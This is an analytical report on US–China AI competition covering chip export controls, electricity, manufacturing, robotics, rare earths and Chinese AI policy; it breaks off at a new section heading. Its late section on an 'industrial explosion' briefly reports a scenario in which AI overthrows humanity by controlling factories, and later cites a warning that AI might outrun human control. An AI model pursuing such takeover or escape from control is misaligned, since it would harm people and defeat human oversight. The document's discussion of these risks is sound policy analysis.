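Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a similar reaction among software developers. They counted how often people "forked" projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, meaning they copied a project to their own account to work on it. They compared fork counts in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which funded American chip factories, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They checked whether forks of language-model projects increased more in China than in the United States, and whether this difference was bigger than for other software.

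Jin and colleagues found that the number of forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 a week among developers they associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also published more papers, relative to Americans, on getting good results from limited compute. Jin and colleagues conclude that the controls are associated with a more open and possibly more resilient Chinese AI industry, but do not claim to have shown that the controls caused it.

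They used a crude method to tell Chinese developers from American ones, counting a fork as Chinese if its timestamp was before 18:00 and American if it was later. The "Chinese" period covers 18 hours of the day and, because GitHub's public records use universal time, includes the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. If people forked projects at a steady rate all day, three-quarters of the forks would look Chinese wherever those people lived, and the Chinese increase would be three times as large as the American one. The Chinese increase was actually 12 times as large, so the uneven split of the day cannot explain all of the difference, but some of the extra activity may have come from other countries.

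The timing is also a problem. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the last set of controls, so Chinese developers would probably have copied more AI projects that month even without the controls. The rise in efficiency papers is measured in raw numbers, and China was publishing more AI research of every kind, so the count could have risen without any change in priorities. China was also promoting open-source software years before the chip controls, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

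Even a perfect version of the study would be weak evidence of whether China is replacing American chips, since developers can run open-weight models on either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips. The H200 affair is better evidence. When the United States relaxed its controls, the Chinese government held back imports even though Chinese companies wanted far more American chips than they could get. Beijing may have learned from the controls that Washington could cut off the supply at any time, in which case allowing a few sales again would not restore its trust.

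Selling more Nvidia chips to China might not slow Huawei much in the next few years. Huawei is short of factory capacity, and as long as it can sell every chip it makes, competition from Nvidia won't reduce its output. The argument that exports weaken Huawei becomes stronger once Chinese factories can make enough chips to meet demand, because Huawei would then have to compete with Nvidia for customers.

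Restrictions on chipmaking tools directly affect China's capacity to make chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Blocking more tools could therefore hold back Chinese chipmakers for longer than blocking chip sales, although it would also give Chinese toolmakers more reason to catch up. It would require help from allies whose companies could lose business. One is the Netherlands, home of the toolmaker ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

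## Who leads in electricity, and whether it limits AI

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is building power plants much faster. Some people in the AI industry think this could decide the AI competition, because chips can't run without power. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres in the United States, said in January 2026 that electricity was the main limit on AI. He expected the industry to be making "more chips than we can turn on — except for China" within the year, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026).

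A power plant's capacity is the most electricity it can produce at one moment, usually measured in gigawatts (GW). The energy it produces over time is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt of capacity running nonstop for a year produces 8.76 TWh.

China's generation figure comes from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. Its consumption and new capacity figures come from its National Energy Administration (NEA), as reported in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) and The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026), respectively. The figure for new American capacity comes from the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). North American Clean Energy's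 *Renewables Were 26% of U.S. Electrical Generation* cites EIA data showing that wind produced 464 TWh in 2025, or 10.3 per cent of American electricity, which implies total generation of about 4,500 TWh. According to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of American demand, which implies total consumption of about 4,000 TWh. The prices come from a *Washington Post* calculation cited in Zheng's *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (2026), published in the state-run *China Daily*.

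| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | About 4,500 TWh | 10,575 TWh | North American Clean Energy; National Bureau of Statistics of China |
| Electricity used | About 4,000 TWh (2023) | 10,368 TWh (2025) | CSIS; S&P Global |
| Capacity added in 2025, without batteries | 38 GW | 543 GW | U.S. Energy Information Administration; The Star |
| Solar capacity added in 2025 | 27.2 GW | 315 GW | U.S. Energy Information Administration; The Star |
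| Price of power for data centres, per kilowatt-hour | About 9 cents | About 3 cents | Zheng |
| Data centres' share of demand in 2030 (forecast) | Almost 7% | 2% | Energy Connects |

Electricity prices are the least reliable figures here. Factories on China's coast often pay close to the American industrial average of 8 or 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. Data centres in some inland provinces get special rates, and the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that local governments had cut power bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips.

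China also invests more in energy than the United States. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that China was spending almost as much on energy as the United States and the European Union combined. Spending on China's major energy projects passed 3.5 trillion yuan (about $502 billion) that year, according to Xinhua's *China's completed investment in key energy projects tops 3.5 trln yuan* (2026). That total includes some projects outside the power industry, such as hydrogen.

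### Which year, and which American figure

China added the 543 GW in 2025, according to official figures, though some accounts date it to 2024. Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) cites NEA figures showing total capacity of 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1 per cent in a year. That is an increase of about 540 GW. In 2024 China added 429 GW, according to the Delaware Valley Journal.

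The American figure needs correcting too. Xu and Wong's *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained* compares China's additions with 64 GW for the United States. That number, from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), is the total that developers planned for the year as of that summer. They ended up adding 53 GW, the most since 2002, including 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

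China's official total of 543 GW excludes batteries. Without batteries, the American total is 38 GW, so the like-for-like ratio is about 14 to one. American federal regulators separately counted 36.6 GW, according to pv magazine's *US adds 26.6 GW of solar in 2025 as renewables dominate* (2026). China's total includes small rooftop systems, but neither American count does. Adding the roughly 6 GW of these that Americans installed in 2025 lowers the ratio to about 12 to one.

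### Why capacity overstates the gap

Most of China's new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night and little under cloud. Over a year, 100 GW of solar running at an average of 14 per cent of its maximum produces

100 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.14 ≈ 123 TWh

The same capacity in nuclear plants, running at 91 per cent of full output, the average for American reactors in 2025, would produce about 797 TWh, more than six times as much.

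Chinese solar produced about 13 per cent of its maximum possible output in 2025, judging by its generation and average capacity that year. American solar farms typically produce about 24 per cent, partly because many are in sunny states and have panels that turn to follow the sun. China added nearly 12 times as much solar capacity as the United States in 2025, but at those rates the new panels would produce only about six times as much electricity.

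Wind and solar make up 47.3 per cent of China's capacity but 22 per cent of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Capacity grew by 16.1 per cent in 2025 but generation by only 4.8 per cent, and the average plant ran for 312 fewer hours than in 2024.

China generates about 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States, and its lead is still growing quickly. Chinese output rose by about 480 TWh in 2025, more than a tenth of total US generation. But China has four times as many people, and manufacturing and construction use 64 per cent of its electricity, so its larger total doesn't prove that it has more to spare for AI.

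### What data centres need

The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh worldwide in 2024, 45 per cent of it in the United States and 25 per cent in China. That is about 4 per cent of American generation and 1 per cent of Chinese. Energy Connects reports that the research company BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for 38 per cent of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, but 6 per cent in China, where industry and electric cars will add far more.

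Forecasts of data centres' electricity demand in the United States vary widely. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) gives a range of 6.7 to 12 per cent of the country's electricity by 2028. Anthropic expected in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Drawn constantly, 50 GW would come to 438 TWh a year, about a tenth of what the country generates now.

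American developers could add that much energy if they carried out their plans. They planned 86 GW of new capacity for 2026, including 43.4 GW of solar, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas, with batteries making up most of the rest. At typical American rates, the new plants would generate about 160 TWh a year, enough to meet the average needs of 18 GW of data centres. Three years of such additions would cover Anthropic's 50 GW if no old plants closed and nobody else needed the extra power. Neither is likely, and in 2025 developers built only about five-sixths of the capacity that, as of that summer, they planned to add that year.

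Solar, wind and batteries make up 93 per cent of the capacity planned for 2026, yet Trump opposes renewable energy, and some projects have faced cancellation or delay. Michael Davidson, who studies energy policy at the University of California San Diego, described the government's approach to Bloomberg as "essentially shooting ourselves in the foot". A government that put beating China first would probably welcome the plants that developers are readiest to build, so competition with China has not overridden the administration's other preferences here.

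### Why American data centres wait for power

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the United States has enough energy but has difficulty connecting so many new data centres to the grid. When a developer asks the local utility for a connection, the utility studies whether its lines, substations and available power plants could serve the data centre when the grid is under the most strain, such as on a very hot afternoon. If they couldn't, someone has to build more equipment before the data centre can connect.

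These requests form a queue. If one developer drops out, the utility may have to redo its studies for the projects behind it. Developers often apply in several places for a single data centre, so the requests add up to more than the real demand. New power plants have their own queue, so a supply shortage can take years to fix even when someone is willing to pay for the plant.

The grid must be able to meet the year's highest demand, so it has unused capacity most of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that it could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their annual use by an average of 0.25 per cent. For one data centre, that is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. A 2025 Texas law adopts part of this idea by letting the state's grid operator order new users of 75 megawatts or more to cut their demand in an emergency.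 It also makes them disclose similar connection requests they have made elsewhere, which should help clear duplicates from the queue.

Shortages are already appearing in some regions. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. The price it pays, which is set by auction, rose by more than 800 per cent in a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *America has the chips. Here's what it's missing in race with China*. Data centres explain only part of the rise, because PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of plants. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that data centres added at least $15 a month to a typical Ohio household's electricity bill in the summer of 2025.

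Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power. Google is building solar farms and batteries alongside data centres in Texas, according to Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*. Others install gas turbines, which run day and night but pollute the local air. On-site gas usually costs more than grid power, but waiting can cost far more. For example, a 100-megawatt data centre might contain $4 billion of equipment that loses its value over five years. If its own gas plant adds 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year on gas costs an extra $44 million, while a year of idle equipment wastes $800 million. The main obstacle is getting the turbines, because manufacturers have orders for years ahead.

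### How much spare power China has

David Fishman, a consultant at the Lantau Group who follows Chinese electricity, told Roytburg that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100 per cent. A reserve margin is how far available capacity exceeds peak demand, so a margin of 100 per cent means capacity is twice peak demand. Fishman put the usual margin in American regions at 15 per cent.

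His figure for China seems too high if it means power that operators can call on at any time. Sxcoal's *China's 2025 energy supply reaps best results of the 14th FYP, NEA* reports that China used more than 1,000 TWh in both July and August 2025. Average demand in those months was therefore at least 1,344 GW, and the NEA put the summer peak at just over 1,500 GW. China ended the year with about 2,050 GW of thermal, hydroelectric and nuclear capacity. Even if all those plants could run at full power, the margin over the peak would be about 36 per cent. Adding the country's 100 GW of batteries would raise it to 43 per cent while they stayed charged.

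Counting all wind and solar at full capacity would push the margin above 150 per cent, so Fishman may be counting only part of their capacity. But many households turn on their lights and air conditioners after sunset, so American grid operators count only a fraction of solar capacity. That makes 36 per cent the better figure to compare with their 15 per cent.

The regional outages in China between 2020 and 2022, which Xu and Wong mention, also show that spare plants don't guarantee enough power. In 2021 many coal plants cut output because coal cost more than they could earn by burning it, and in 2022 a drought reduced hydropower in Sichuan. A national margin also includes plants far from where power is needed. Lines between provinces can carry 370 GW, about a quarter of peak demand.

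Fishman is still right that China has plenty of power for AI. If it kept an American-style margin of 15 per cent, it would have roughly 300 GW left over. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that all the world's AI data centres could draw about a tenth of that in late 2025. Goldman Sachs similarly forecast that China's spare capacity in 2030 will be more than three times the world's data-centre demand.

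Much of China's cheapest power is in the west and north, far from most users. In 2022 China launched a plan, Eastern Data, Western Compute, to put more data centres there. The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China* adds that the west is cooler, so data centres spend less energy on cooling. The distance does little harm to AI, because a signal takes about a hundredth of a second to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre. That delay hardly matters to someone waiting for a chatbot's answer, and doesn't matter at all for training a model in a single data centre. Power use by internet data services in Guizhou, an inland province in the south-west, rose by 95 per cent in 2025.

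### Power or chips

Cheap power helps China run AI data centres, but its chips appear to need more electricity than American ones for the same computing. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the computing equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, draws 170 megawatts and has as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, whereas an Nvidia server with eight H100s draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The Huawei figure may include equipment outside the servers, which would exaggerate the difference. But comparing with the H100 also understates the American advantage, because the newest American chips are much more efficient.

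China can easily afford the extra electricity. The Horinger data centre cost about $6.4 billion to build. Electricity for its equipment would cost $45 million a year at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, or $134 million at 9 cents. The lower price would save $89 million a year, about 7 per cent of the $1.28 billion a year it would cost to replace the data centre every five years. This helps to offset inefficient chips, but it is too small to determine which country leads.

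Chips are clearly a tighter limit on China's AI than electricity, and more electricity can't make up for the chips it lacks. Huawei and Cambricon's expected output for 2026, equal to perhaps 625,000 H100s, would need 1.3 GW, or about 11.5 TWh a year, if it used as much power per unit of computing as the Horinger data centre. China's annual electricity generation grew by that much about every nine days in 2025. Horinger has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

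It is harder to tell whether electricity limits AI in the United States. Samantha Gross of Brookings said in early 2026 that AI developers' growth depended on the availability of power, not chips. A few months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that his company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. But Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In its overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, Epoch reports that demand still exceeds supply. That would probably not be the case if American companies were generally buying more chips than they could turn on. Anthropic also spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year.

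Across the United States as a whole, chips still seem to limit AI at least as much as power does. At a particular site, power is often the tighter limit and determines when a data centre can open. A long wait for a grid connection is a good reason to approve power lines faster, but not to drop safety tests on AI models, because skipping two weeks of testing doesn't get a laboratory its power line any sooner.

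China has generated more electricity than the United States since about 2011 but has not taken the lead in AI models, so abundant power alone has not been enough. Power could matter more if Chinese factories learn to mass-produce advanced chips. BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3,400 GW of capacity over five years, almost six times as much as the United States. If American AI needed 50 GW in 2028 and that doubled every year, it would need 200 GW by 2030, or nearly 40 per cent of the electricity the country generates today. The United States would struggle to supply that much in time, while China might have enough power as well as the chips to use it.

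## Who leads in manufacturing, and what it adds to AI

China's factories produce nearly twice as much as American ones by value and install about nine times as many robots a year, but American factories still have more robots per worker.

Economists usually compare countries by value added. Our World in Data's *Share of manufacturing in gross domestic product (GDP)* defines this as total output minus inputs. If a carmaker buys $20,000 of parts and sells the finished car for $25,000, it has added $5,000 of value. This avoids counting the same steel twice, once when the mill sells it and again as part of the car.

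In the table below, China's share of the world total comes from Opportimes' *China leads global value-added manufacturing* (2025). The American share and the forecasts by the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) come from ChinaTalk's *Manufacturing’s Missing Revolution*. The robot figures come from a trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives total installations, *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives robots per worker, and *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) and *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) give carmakers' installations.

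| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing value added, 2024 | About 15% | 27% | ChinaTalk; Opportimes |
| The same share in 2030 (forecast) | 11% | 45% | ChinaTalk |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Almost 38,500 | 354,000 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Robots that carmakers installed in 2025 | 13,500 | 78,900 | International Federation of Robotics; International Federation of Robotics |
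| Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2025 | 323 | 193 | International Federation of Robotics |

### Why estimates of China's share differ

ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) puts China's share of global manufacturing at 26 to 30 per cent, up from 6 per cent around 2000. UN figures republished by Voronoi put it at 31 per cent in 2022. Exchange rates and prices explain part of the difference. Between 2022 and 2024 the yuan lost about 6 per cent of its value against the dollar and Chinese factory prices fell, so China's share in dollars could shrink even as its factories made more goods.

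The share also depends on what economists count. By gross output, which includes the full value of everything a factory sells, China made about 35 per cent of the world total in 2020, because its factories buy so many parts from one another. It varies by industry as well. China makes more than half of the world's textiles, about a quarter of its vehicles and less than 20 per cent of its furniture, according to Baldwin, in *Is China Still the World’s Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*

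Value added probably understates what China's factories could contribute to AI or a war, because it depends on prices. If a Chinese drone sells for half the price of an equally good American one, it adds less to the total.

UNIDO's forecast that China will account for 45 per cent of world manufacturing by 2030 looks too high. To reach that share from 27 per cent in 2024, Chinese manufacturing would have to grow about 14 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. China's industry minister said in China Daily's *China drives over 30% of global manufacturing growth during 2021-2025* (2025) that the country was contributing over 30 per cent of world manufacturing growth. Because China already makes nearly 30 per cent of the world's goods, contributing a little more than that to growth raises its share only slowly.

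### Robots in total and per worker

China installed 59 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. The United States came second with about 6 per cent, ahead of Japan. China has fewer robots per worker than the United States because its factory workforce is much larger. It had 2 million robots in 2024, or 166 per 10,000 workers, which implies about 120 million factory workers, compared with about 13 million in the United States.

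Many articles still say that China has more robots per worker than the United States. They rely on a 2024 figure from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which put China at 470 robots per 10,000 workers. The IFR now uses employment data from China's economic census, and its figure for China is lower. China has added robots since 2024, so the drop must come from a larger count of workers.

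China is catching up quickly even on the new figures. Its number of robots per 10,000 workers has risen by 147 since 2020, or about 29 a year. At that pace, it would reach today's American level in about four and a half years.

Chinese factories also depend on foreign robots. Japanese, European and other foreign suppliers increased their robot sales in China by 27 per cent in 2025, while Chinese suppliers increased theirs by 15 per cent. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese companies supplied 80 per cent of the robots in the country's food and drink industry but only 31 per cent in its car industry. It also warns that Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases, because local governments subsidise those purchases.

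### Batteries, ships, drones and humanoids

China is further ahead in several products that matter for data centres or war. It makes more than three-quarters of the world's battery cells. Its shipyards build more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, while American yards build well under 1 per cent. One Chinese company, DJI, sells most of the world's consumer and commercial drones. China also makes the most transformers of any country. These change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then supply buildings safely. Peacetime output is a better guide to how quickly a country could replace its losses in a long war than to who would win a short one.

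Humanoid robots get more attention than their numbers justify. Companies sold about 16,000 in 2025, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues, which is less than 3 per cent of the number of industrial robots that factories installed that year. Most came from China, where one company, Unitree, said it had made more than 5,000. State-backed buyers created some of the demand. China Mobile, for example, bought $17 million worth from several companies, including Unitree, in which it is an investor.

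Many of these robots still need a person to control them remotely. In *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the IFR says their use in real production is limited to demonstrations and pilot projects. In its current five-year plan, China expects humanoids to become a commercial product only towards 2030.

### Which parts of China's AI effort depend on factories

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese companies focus on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. He thinks government policy and a shortage of chips and money pushed them towards this.

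AI efficiency comes mostly from better model design and little from manufacturing. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks while probably using far fewer chips. Adoption abroad has mostly meant people downloading free models, which doesn't require factories.

Manufacturing helps AI most when AI is built into physical products, because robots use many of the same batteries, motors and sensors as electric cars and phones. Chinese companies have already released phones whose AI assistants can operate apps, though they have run into problems with popular apps such as WeChat.

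Factories could make a country stronger in AI by helping it build data centres faster, by making machines for AI to control, or by supplying AI developers with data and customers.

### Building data centres faster

Brookings reports that over four years China added as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has. China makes its own solar panels, transformers and cables, so it can do this without waiting for foreign suppliers. But it is short of advanced chips, so faster construction currently does little for its frontier models.

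The United States has the opposite problem. Chan lists transformers and high-voltage transmission equipment among the bottlenecks for American data centres. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would meet about 80 per cent of American demand for large power transformers in 2025, and half of demand for the smaller ones that serve neighbourhoods and buildings. Much of the imported equipment comes from Mexico, South Korea and other friendly countries, so losing Chinese suppliers would be more likely to delay construction than to stop it.

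Batteries are a greater weakness. About two-thirds of American lithium-ion battery imports came from China in 2024, and developers planned to add about 24 GW of grid batteries in 2026. Data centres also use batteries for backup power.

Waiting for a part can be expensive even when the part is cheap, as a transformer is, because a data centre's chips lose value while they sit idle. An American builder would therefore pay far more than the usual price to get a transformer sooner, but offering more doesn't help if every factory is fully booked.

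### Machines for AI to control

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States, because suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries are close by. American companies are stronger in software. Chan considers Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence among the best at making AI models for robots. Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving cars, although Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding quickly.

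In peacetime an American company can buy a Chinese robot and run its own model on it, so cheap Chinese hardware can help American developers too. The US can rely on Chinese hardware much less for weapons. In November 2025 the US Army said it wanted to buy at least a million drones over two or three years, up from about 50,000 a year. Its suppliers would need motors, magnets and batteries in quantities that Chinese factories already make. If a war used up millions of drones, the ability to replace them might matter more than a small lead in software.

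### Data and customers from factories

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet, but no similar source of data exists for physical work, so developers have to record people or robots doing tasks. Chinese local governments have set up laboratories where human operators control robots to produce this data, and a national centre encourages companies to pool what they collect. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think China has a decisive lead in real-world data.

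Most industrial robots repeat motions that engineers programmed in advance, so data from an arm that makes the same weld 10,000 times is of little use for training a general-purpose robot. Humanoids and laboratory robots doing varied tasks produce more useful data, but there are few of them so far. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that the United States has better data, including industrial and physical data, and more compute to process it. The compute argument is more convincing, because raw recordings are useless until someone trains a model on them.

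Chinese factories are also potential customers for AI companies. A car factory in Chongqing with more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles produces a car every 60 seconds, for 20 per cent less than traditional methods. An AI company that improved such a factory could sell the same system to many others. But this market is at an early stage, and the IFR expects AI to spread widely among traditional industrial robots only over the next five to ten years.

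Automated factories could also make too much. TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made* warns that companies with expensive AI equipment may keep producing even when demand is low, which could lead them to sell goods abroad below cost. Low profits would leave them with less to spend on AI.

### Rare earths as leverage

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, among other things. The magnets go into the motors of drones, robots and cooling fans, and one of the metals, yttrium, protects gas turbine blades from heat. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the magnets.

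In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials approved licences slowly, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week. The United States responded with its own restrictions on jet engine parts and chip-design software. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up licences, and in early July the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on the software.

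On October 9 China added five more metals to the list and claimed the right to license goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. It would review applications involving advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses, case by case. The United States had long used similar rules to control foreign goods that depend on American technology. Three weeks later Trump and Xi reached a truce. China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones.

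These exchanges are better evidence of influence than officials' speeches about China, because each government gave up a specific measure in return for another. The exchanges changed export controls but not safeguards on American AI models. The truce left the April licensing rules in place, so American manufacturers still depended on Chinese approvals in 2026. That fits JPMorganChase's view that dependence on Chinese minerals has made Washington slow to retaliate.

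The dependence is mutual. China still needs foreign chips, chipmaking tools and aircraft parts. According to Baldwin, it is the world's largest importer of industrial inputs as well as the largest exporter. Each country can therefore hurt the other, but doing so would invite a response.

Using this leverage also weakens it over time. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010. Japan paid for mines elsewhere and reduced its reliance on China from about 90 per cent to 60 per cent over the following decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, but the factory it needs will not open until 2028. China will probably keep much of its leverage until then, and longer for the scarcest metals.

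### What American industrial policy has achieved

Congress passed large subsidies for chip factories and clean energy in 2022. Spending on factory construction roughly tripled between early 2021 and mid-2024 before falling back. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, now produces advanced chips in Arizona, and the South Korean company LG began making grid batteries in Michigan in 2025.

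There is less evidence of a broader revival. The American share of world manufacturing fell from nearly 25 per cent in 2000 to about 15 per cent in 2024, and factory employment fell in 2025 despite Trump's tariffs. ChinaTalk cites a New York Federal Reserve analysis that found no growth in manufacturing productivity between 2007 and 2022. That is a poor result for earlier programmes, but it is little evidence about the 2022 subsidies, because most of the factories they funded opened later.

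American companies installed 12 per cent more robots in 2025 than in 2024, but the International Federation of Robotics attributes the recovery largely to the food industry and businesses outside manufacturing. Carmakers, the biggest buyers, installed 1 per cent fewer. The subsidies seem to have brought in some factories that the country lacked, without making American manufacturing as a whole more competitive.

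### If AI could do physical work

China's larger industrial base would matter much more if AI could run factories without people. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which robots build factories that make more robots. Manufacturing growth now depends partly on finding workers. If factories could make robots to do the work, output could keep doubling for as long as energy and materials lasted.

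They expect the change to begin with AI directing human workers, for example through cameras and earpieces. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold, as workers and management improve and more people move into manual jobs. Robots would then gradually replace the human workers.

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the robots could multiply by comparing a year of American manufacturing output with the value of the factories and machines behind it. Value added in 2022 was about 48 per cent of that capital, so manufacturing would need about two years to produce as much equipment as it already had. They shorten this to a year or less because AI could run the factories better and around the clock. The method is crude because factories also need mines, power plants and roads, and much of what they make is food or clothing, not machinery.

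*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used more detailed data and reached a similar answer. Binder started with US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one uses. He then assumed that robots replaced human workers and calculated the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output doubled about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Growth would start more slowly because there are so few robots today. He expects the first doubling of electricity generation, for example, to take about four years.

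A head start could make up for a smaller industrial base. China's manufacturing is about 1.8 times as large as America's. If output doubled every year in both countries, the United States would have to start about ten months earlier to match China, since 2 to the power of 0.85 is about 1.8. If doubling took two years, it would need about 20 months. The American lead in models has averaged seven months since 2023, which would be too short in either case. This calculation assumes that a lead in models becomes an equal lead in automated factories, and it leaves out America's larger supply of compute, which would help it run more robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the question of whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one, and these numbers suggest it could.

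They also show why rapid growth would make safeguards harder to keep. If output doubled every year, a rule that delayed the first automated factories by a year would leave a country with half the output it would otherwise have had. Binder argues that if the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Yet Davidson and Hadshar note that faster growth could also let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many of the ways it might do so involve controlling factories and machines. Faster growth would therefore increase both the output lost to a safeguard and the danger it protects against.

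Economists have several objections. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Matt Clancy accepts that AI could transform the economy but points out that earlier transformative technologies did not cause explosive growth. Binder replies that none of them could replace workers altogether. Another objection is that some tasks may resist automation. He calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers stopped it. This assumes that people can move into those jobs, which is doubtful if the jobs need rare skills.

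In a comment on Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo objects that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Binder's calculation assumes that AI can already do the physical work, which today's robots often can't do without a human operator.

China's existing factories may also be the wrong kind. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that the important change will be AI that can design machines and production lines together, rather than AI that controls robots in today's factories. If so, a country with better AI could build new factories that make much of China's equipment obsolete, though it would still need a supply chain like China's to build the first ones.

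There is little sign of explosive growth so far. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025, and at that rate it would double in eight years. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to grow by about 7 per cent a year between 2026 and 2029.

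## What China is aiming for and how it regulates AI

The Chinese government has set targets for how widely people use AI, but it has not published a target for reaching AGI. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say AGI is their goal. Whether China is racing to AGI therefore depends partly on whether "China" means the government or these companies.

### What the government has planned

In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI Plus plan, which covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Its goal for 2035 is for China to have entered "a new stage of development of the intelligent economy and intelligent society". The plan does not mention AGI.

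The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions exploring paths to general AI. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that the plan binds government bodies across the country and that central funds must go first to the major tasks it names, so the mention has some significance. But a promise to explore is much weaker than a numerical target with a deadline, and the Chinese term for general AI can also mean AI with many uses.

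Beijing has also not pooled China's scarce chips, which are spread across many developers. Jernite and colleagues count twelve Chinese organisations that have trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters, and six in the United States. China has about a fifth as much compute, so if each country divided its compute evenly among these developers, each Chinese developer would have about a tenth as much as each American one. This dispersion is good evidence that China is not running a state AGI project, but it doesn't rule out a race between companies. The American government has not pooled its country's compute either.

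Some state-linked researchers also seem to think AGI is a distant concern. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Officials may be changing their minds. In September 2026 a Chinese standards body warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and that its development might outrun human control.

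### What the companies want

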